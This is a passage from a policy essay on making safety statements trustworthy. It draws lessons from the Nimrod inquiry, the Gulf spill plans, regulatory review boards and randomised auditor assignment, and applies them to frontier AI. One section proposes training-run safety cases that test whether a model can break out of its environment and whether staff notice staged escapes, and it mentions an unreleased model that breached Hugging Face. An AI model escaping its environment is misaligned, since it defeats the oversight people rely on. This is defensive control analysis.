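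Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard at H73. But Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

An inquiry's verdict on a safety case needs some caution, because after an accident investigators can usually find some document that failed to predict it. Here the evidence against the authors is unusually strong, because they had written the hazard down themselves.

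The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have noticed the problem. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. He also listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. For example, they gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones and described ageing aircraft as they were originally designed.

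Many of these complaints were old. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and keep them short. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in a speech to an oil and gas conference. He praised the new Military Aviation Authority for acting on them, but he was judging the response to his own recommendations, and his praise does not show whether aircraft became safer.

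### The Gulf of Mexico spill plans

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped from BP's Macondo well. The federal government had approved BP's regional spill response plan, which was about 580 pages long.

The plan listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, along with walruses, sea otters and other animals that don't live in the Gulf, according to Associated Press' *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed*. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had nearly the same plan. The Press Herald reported that one small Texas subcontractor had written all five plans and that three of them listed the dead expert, while Mother Jones counted four. At a congressional hearing that June, Representative Edward Markey told the companies' executives, "The only technology you seem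 to be relying on is the Xerox machine" (quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform).

The walruses proved that someone had copied the text, but removing them would not have made the Gulf any safer. The more serious fault was that the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, according to the campaign group PEER in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*. BP could hardly have written that part honestly. The staff of the national commission on the disaster found that BP's only tested way to stop such a blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes a long time (quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010)).

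The industry had sounded much more confident. In his opening statement at the hearing, Markey (2010) recalled BP's claim that it could handle a spill the size of the Exxon Valdez disaster every day. According to a later letter from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010), the oil executives at the hearing agreed that their plans had significant flaws. Representative Bart Stupak had already concluded that the other companies were "just as unprepared" as BP (Stupak, *Opening Statement*, 2010).

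The government's own estimate didn't help either, because it gave nobody a reason to ask how BP would deal with a huge spill. The Interior Department had put the most likely size of a large spill in the lease area at 4,600 barrels, and the Macondo spill was more than 850 times larger. The estimate may still have been correct, since a huge spill can be possible even if the most likely large spill is much smaller.

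The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed a "culture of complacency" in industry and government. In recommendations reprinted in IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, it called for a regulator with political autonomy and technical expertise, and for plans that realistically assess what a company can do.

### Plans that mainly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke described this kind of plan in *Mission Improbable* (1999), eleven years before the Gulf disaster, and called such plans "fantasy documents". His cases include plans to clean up very large oil spills, evacuate the area around a nuclear power station, and protect the population in a nuclear war. In each case an organisation promised to control something it had almost no experience of controlling.

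Clarke does not think the planners were necessarily lying. An organisation that wants permission to do something dangerous has to show that it can handle the worst case. If nobody has ever handled one, the planners look for something familiar that seems similar, such as a small spill, and assume that a large one differs only in size. The plan then leads regulators, the public and often the planners themselves to believe that the danger is under control.

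Clarke's argument is hard to disprove, because it is easy to call any plan a fantasy after it fails. It is more useful before an accident, because it implies that a reviewer should ask whether anyone has done what the plan promises, at that scale and under those conditions. BP would have had to answer no. A developer that promised to recover a model after thieves had copied its weights to computers in several countries would probably have to answer no too. A developer that promised to shut down every running copy of a model within ten minutes could answer yes if it had practised doing so.

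Clarke's account also explains why longer documents don't help. The Gulf plans were each hundreds of pages long, and Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices. A regulator can do more with a short statement such as "we have no tested method for this".

### Review inside government

The first possible check on a rule statement is a reviewer inside government but outside the department that wrote it. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reads draft impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. In 2016 and 2017, it gave negative opinions on about two in five first drafts. After a negative opinion, the responsible department must normally revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, a vice-president of the Commission must decide whether the proposal can go forward.

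The AI Act went through this process. According to the memorandum that accompanied the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Board gave the draft assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, and a positive one in March 2021 after substantial revision. So the Board was willing to reject the assessment of a flagship proposal and could make staff do more work on it. But the assessment it approved still had no figures for the Act's effect on safety. The Board also needs an assessment to review, and the Commission wrote none when it proposed in 2025 to delay the Act's high-risk duties.

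Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee is a panel of outside experts that rates the government's impact assessments. In November 2022 it called the assessment for a Conservative bill to revoke EU laws "not fit for purpose". Two years later it gave the same verdict on a Labour bill to expand employment rights, after rating eight of the 23 separate assessments red. Both bills became law, though the Conservative government dropped its plan to let most of the EU laws expire automatically. That plan had many other critics, so the committee deserves little of the credit for the change.

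The comparison suggests that a reviewer needs the power to send a document back. The EU's Board can make a department produce a better draft, while a British minister can proceed despite embarrassing headlines. Neither record shows that the final laws were better. Departments may submit rough drafts to the Board because they expect comments, so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that bad assessments would otherwise have got through.

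This kind of review begins only when somebody proposes a rule. Livermore gives three reasons why that may never happen for catastrophic risks. There may be no agency with clear responsibility for them, and he gives advanced AI as an example. Most of the people who would suffer live abroad or have not been born, so they can't vote. People also find very small probabilities hard to think about and often avoid doing so.

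His proposed government-wide survey would start with the risks instead. OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, would lead the survey with a group of other agencies and invite public comments at least once. The group could recommend research funding or new legislation as well as rules. After working through the backlog, it would update its findings regularly.

Livermore cites two precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA published about a dozen "prompt letters" asking agencies to act, and he thinks the most successful was one urging the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fats. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred possible reforms that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both efforts may have taken staff away from better projects. Prompt letters may also be harder to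 use for AI, because the FDA already had a draft rule on trans fats, while a letter about frontier models might have no obvious recipient.

### Auditors, certifiers and embedded evaluators

Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house is compatible with the need for independence if outsiders then look for flaws in them. Developers already write their own frameworks and reports, but they still need outsiders to challenge those documents.

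Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks, starting in January 2028. The public will see a redacted summary, while the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the National Law Review. The railway inspector complained about this kind of audit. An auditor can meet the law's requirements by confirming that a company follows its framework, even if the framework is weak.

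The requirement still has some value. An auditor might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters sooner. Preparing for an audit also tends to reveal where a framework is vague, because a company has to know what its framework says to follow it, even if the framework is bad.

#### Independence and who pays

California's legislature has considered two bills about AI auditors. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors.

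SB 813 would have offered certified developers protection in court, which would have given them as strong a reason to choose the easiest certifier as to seek certification at all. If one organisation rejected a third of the models it examined and another rejected none, developers seeking that protection would go to the second, and the first would lose its customers unless it relaxed its standards. Enrolment under AB 1405 would help to remove dishonest auditors, but developers would still choose and pay the honest ones.

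*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much that choice can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These changes cut the false reports by about 80 percent, and the factories in that group then polluted less.

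This is the best evidence for any of the checks considered here, because the researchers compared similar factories and measured a real outcome. Much of the scheme could carry over to AI. A state could charge every large developer a fee, assign the auditors itself, and pay a second team to rerun a few tests. Rechecking a judgement, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, would be harder than taking a second reading from a chimney. Random assignment also helps less when a state has five developers to audit and only three qualified firms.

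#### Access

An independent auditor can still miss a danger if the company decides what the auditor sees. The QinetiQ staff had the BAE reports and didn't read them, but an outside auditor at an AI company may never learn that a report exists. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it found inadequate support for one of the company's conclusions, partly because it could read unpublished material.

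Embedded evaluators would have wider access because they would work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator on site every day can see a test go wrong before anyone summarizes it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years also come to adopt their assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, moves them to another site after at most seven years. A developer's promise would mean more if the evaluators could publish without the developer's approval and the developer could not dismiss them.

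*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on implementing California's SB 53, describes a middle course in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the state currently has to do most of the verifying itself.

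### A safety case for a training run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. These would come earlier than most existing duties, which apply when a developer releases a model. The breach of Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so an earlier check makes sense.

A safety case for training might claim that the model can't reach outside computers, that staff would notice if it tried, and that they could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, the developer could hire people to try to break out of the training environment and report every success. For the second, it could stage some escapes without warning the staff on duty and record how long the staff took to notice. For the third, it could practise stopping a run.

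The Nimrod example suggests that the engineers who run the training should help write the safety case, because they know which safeguards people switch off when they are in a hurry. It also suggests that the executive who signs should state how many known hazards remain open and name the worst. Under that rule, nobody could have presented the Nimrod safety case as finished without closing hazard H73 or lying about a number that others could check. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety researchers whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, also recommend arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", because the first claim leads readers to ask which risks and how.

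Someone must also have the job of arguing against the statement. Kelly warns that organisations often have the skills to build a safety case but not to challenge one. A developer could give a small team a few weeks to write the best case against starting the run, and attach the result to the statement. The team would sometimes be wrong, but the signer could no longer say that nobody had raised its objections.

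A model is harder to review than an aircraft because it changes during training. It may gain the ability to break out of its environment halfway through a run. The safety case would therefore have to specify which test results would stop the run and how often staff will test for them. It is unclear whether developers can predict new abilities well enough to set the testing schedule.

### Looking back

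Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires US agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small entities. They must consider whether the rule is still necessary, what complaints it has drawn, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and what has changed since they last evaluated it.

Agencies do few of these reviews. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has listed 388 completed actions affecting small entities since 1998, but has reviewed or begun reviewing only 46 rules since 1997. The gap overstates the neglect, since some of the 388 may not have had a significant impact and others are less than ten years old. The Forum, a centre-right think tank, blames the poor record on vague definitions, competing review programmes and the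 lack of any penalty. It searched for lawsuits over missing reviews and found none.

Certification makes the problem worse because some agencies conclude that a rule without the label of significant impact never needs a review. Only 219 of the 2,551 active rules in a recent federal agenda, about 8.5 percent, carried that label. An official who wrongly certifies that a rule will have little effect may therefore also cancel the review that would have exposed the mistake. A safety law should instead schedule a later review of every rule whose sponsors certified that it was harmless.

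Even a section 610 review completed on time might not test the original forecast, because none of the five topics the agency must consider requires it to compare what it predicted with what happened. A useful review would list the old predictions beside the results. If the agency had predicted that mandatory testing of frontier models would produce ten dangerous findings a year, and it produced two, the agency would have to work out whether the models were safer than expected or the tests were poor.

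#### Reopening a statement early

Ten years is much too long to wait before reconsidering a statement about a frontier model, which may be obsolete within a year. The signer should have to reconsider the statement whenever something goes wrong. The duct rupture in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", in Haddon-Cave's words. It happened months before the safety case was complete, and a rule that any related failure reopened the case would have sent people back to H73.

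The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires a company to update its model report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its argument for accepting the risk. Illinois requires a yearly review of the safety framework, but under all three US state laws a company can report an incident without reconsidering the statement that the incident contradicts.

Rules for reviewing a safety statement work better when they list the triggering events in advance: an escape from a test environment, a safeguard that was off when the statement assumed it was on, or an outside test that finds an ability the company said it had not found. A vague trigger leaves the decision to the people who least want to review the statement. After a listed event, the signer would have, say, 14 days to confirm the statement with reasons, change it or withdraw it. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws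 could add this requirement with fairly little extra work, because developers will already be reporting many of the events.

The main risk is that companies stop looking for safety problems. If every surprising test result means two weeks of legal work, managers may prefer tests with predictable results. Regulators could reduce this risk by treating a promptly corrected statement as evidence of good faith and reserving penalties for results that a company hid.

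### What the checks cost

The Nimrod team spent nearly four years on its safety case. An AI developer that took that long would have replaced the model several times before finishing. Reviewers can save time by working alongside the developer instead of waiting for a finished document, but this makes them partly responsible for the document. Each extra document that accompanies a regulation also gives opponents something more to sue over, as Livermore warned.

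The threat of lawsuits can also make a statement less honest. Anyone who later sues a company can use its list of open hazards as evidence, so its lawyers will want a shorter list or softer wording. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact that a company listed a hazard as proof of fault, while still letting them use the fact that it left one out.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that some officials at its offshore drilling agency had accepted gifts from oil companies. Those officials worked on collecting royalties, so the gifts don't explain why the agency approved a plan that mentioned walruses. A shortage of staff and expertise may explain more. Legal Planet reports that during the spill, the agency had at most four or five employees in Houston trying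 to oversee BP's efforts to stop the leak.

There are also few people who can judge a frontier model. Suppose a country reviews 24 models a year, and each review takes five experts eight weeks. That comes to 960 weeks of work, or about 21 full-time experts. This is a small team, but each member could probably earn far more at a developer. Of the 18 people whom *Trust but Verify* lists as authors or advisers, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives developers' safety reports. These moves are not improper, and the state clearly gained from one of them, but developers, auditors and regulators are all hiring from the same small group.

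A government with few reviewers has to choose where to use them. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases treated every hazard alike, and the same complaint applies to dividing reviewers' time evenly among models. Studying the three most dangerous models closely would probably do more good than looking quickly at all 24, as long as developers can't predict which models will be studied closely.

### Matching the checks to the failures

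| Failure | Check that addresses it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The authors assume the system is safe | State the number of open hazards; pay a team to argue the opposite | Weak: sensible advice after Nimrod, but no comparison with and without it |
| The authors copy text or promise what nobody has done | Require drills and evidence from the actual site or model | Weak to moderate: the Gulf plans show the failure clearly, but not that drills cure it |
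| Operators take no part | Have front-line staff help write the case | Moderate: the Nimrod and Ladbroke Grove inquiries agree |
| The reviewer depends on the company | Assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat some tests | Strong for factory pollution in Gujarat; untested for frontier AI |
| The reviewer checks only procedure | Give evaluators unpublished material and ask whether the argument is adequate | Weak: METR's review is a promising single case |
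| The government ignores a bad review | Let the reviewer send the assessment back | Moderate for better documents, from the EU's Board; weak for better laws |
| No agency looks at the risk | A regular review that starts from catastrophic risks | Weak: prompt letters and the Obama review are only partial precedents |
| Nobody returns to the statement | Fixed review dates, penalties for missing them, and triggers listed in advance | Section 610 shows that a duty without penalties does little; triggers are largely untested |
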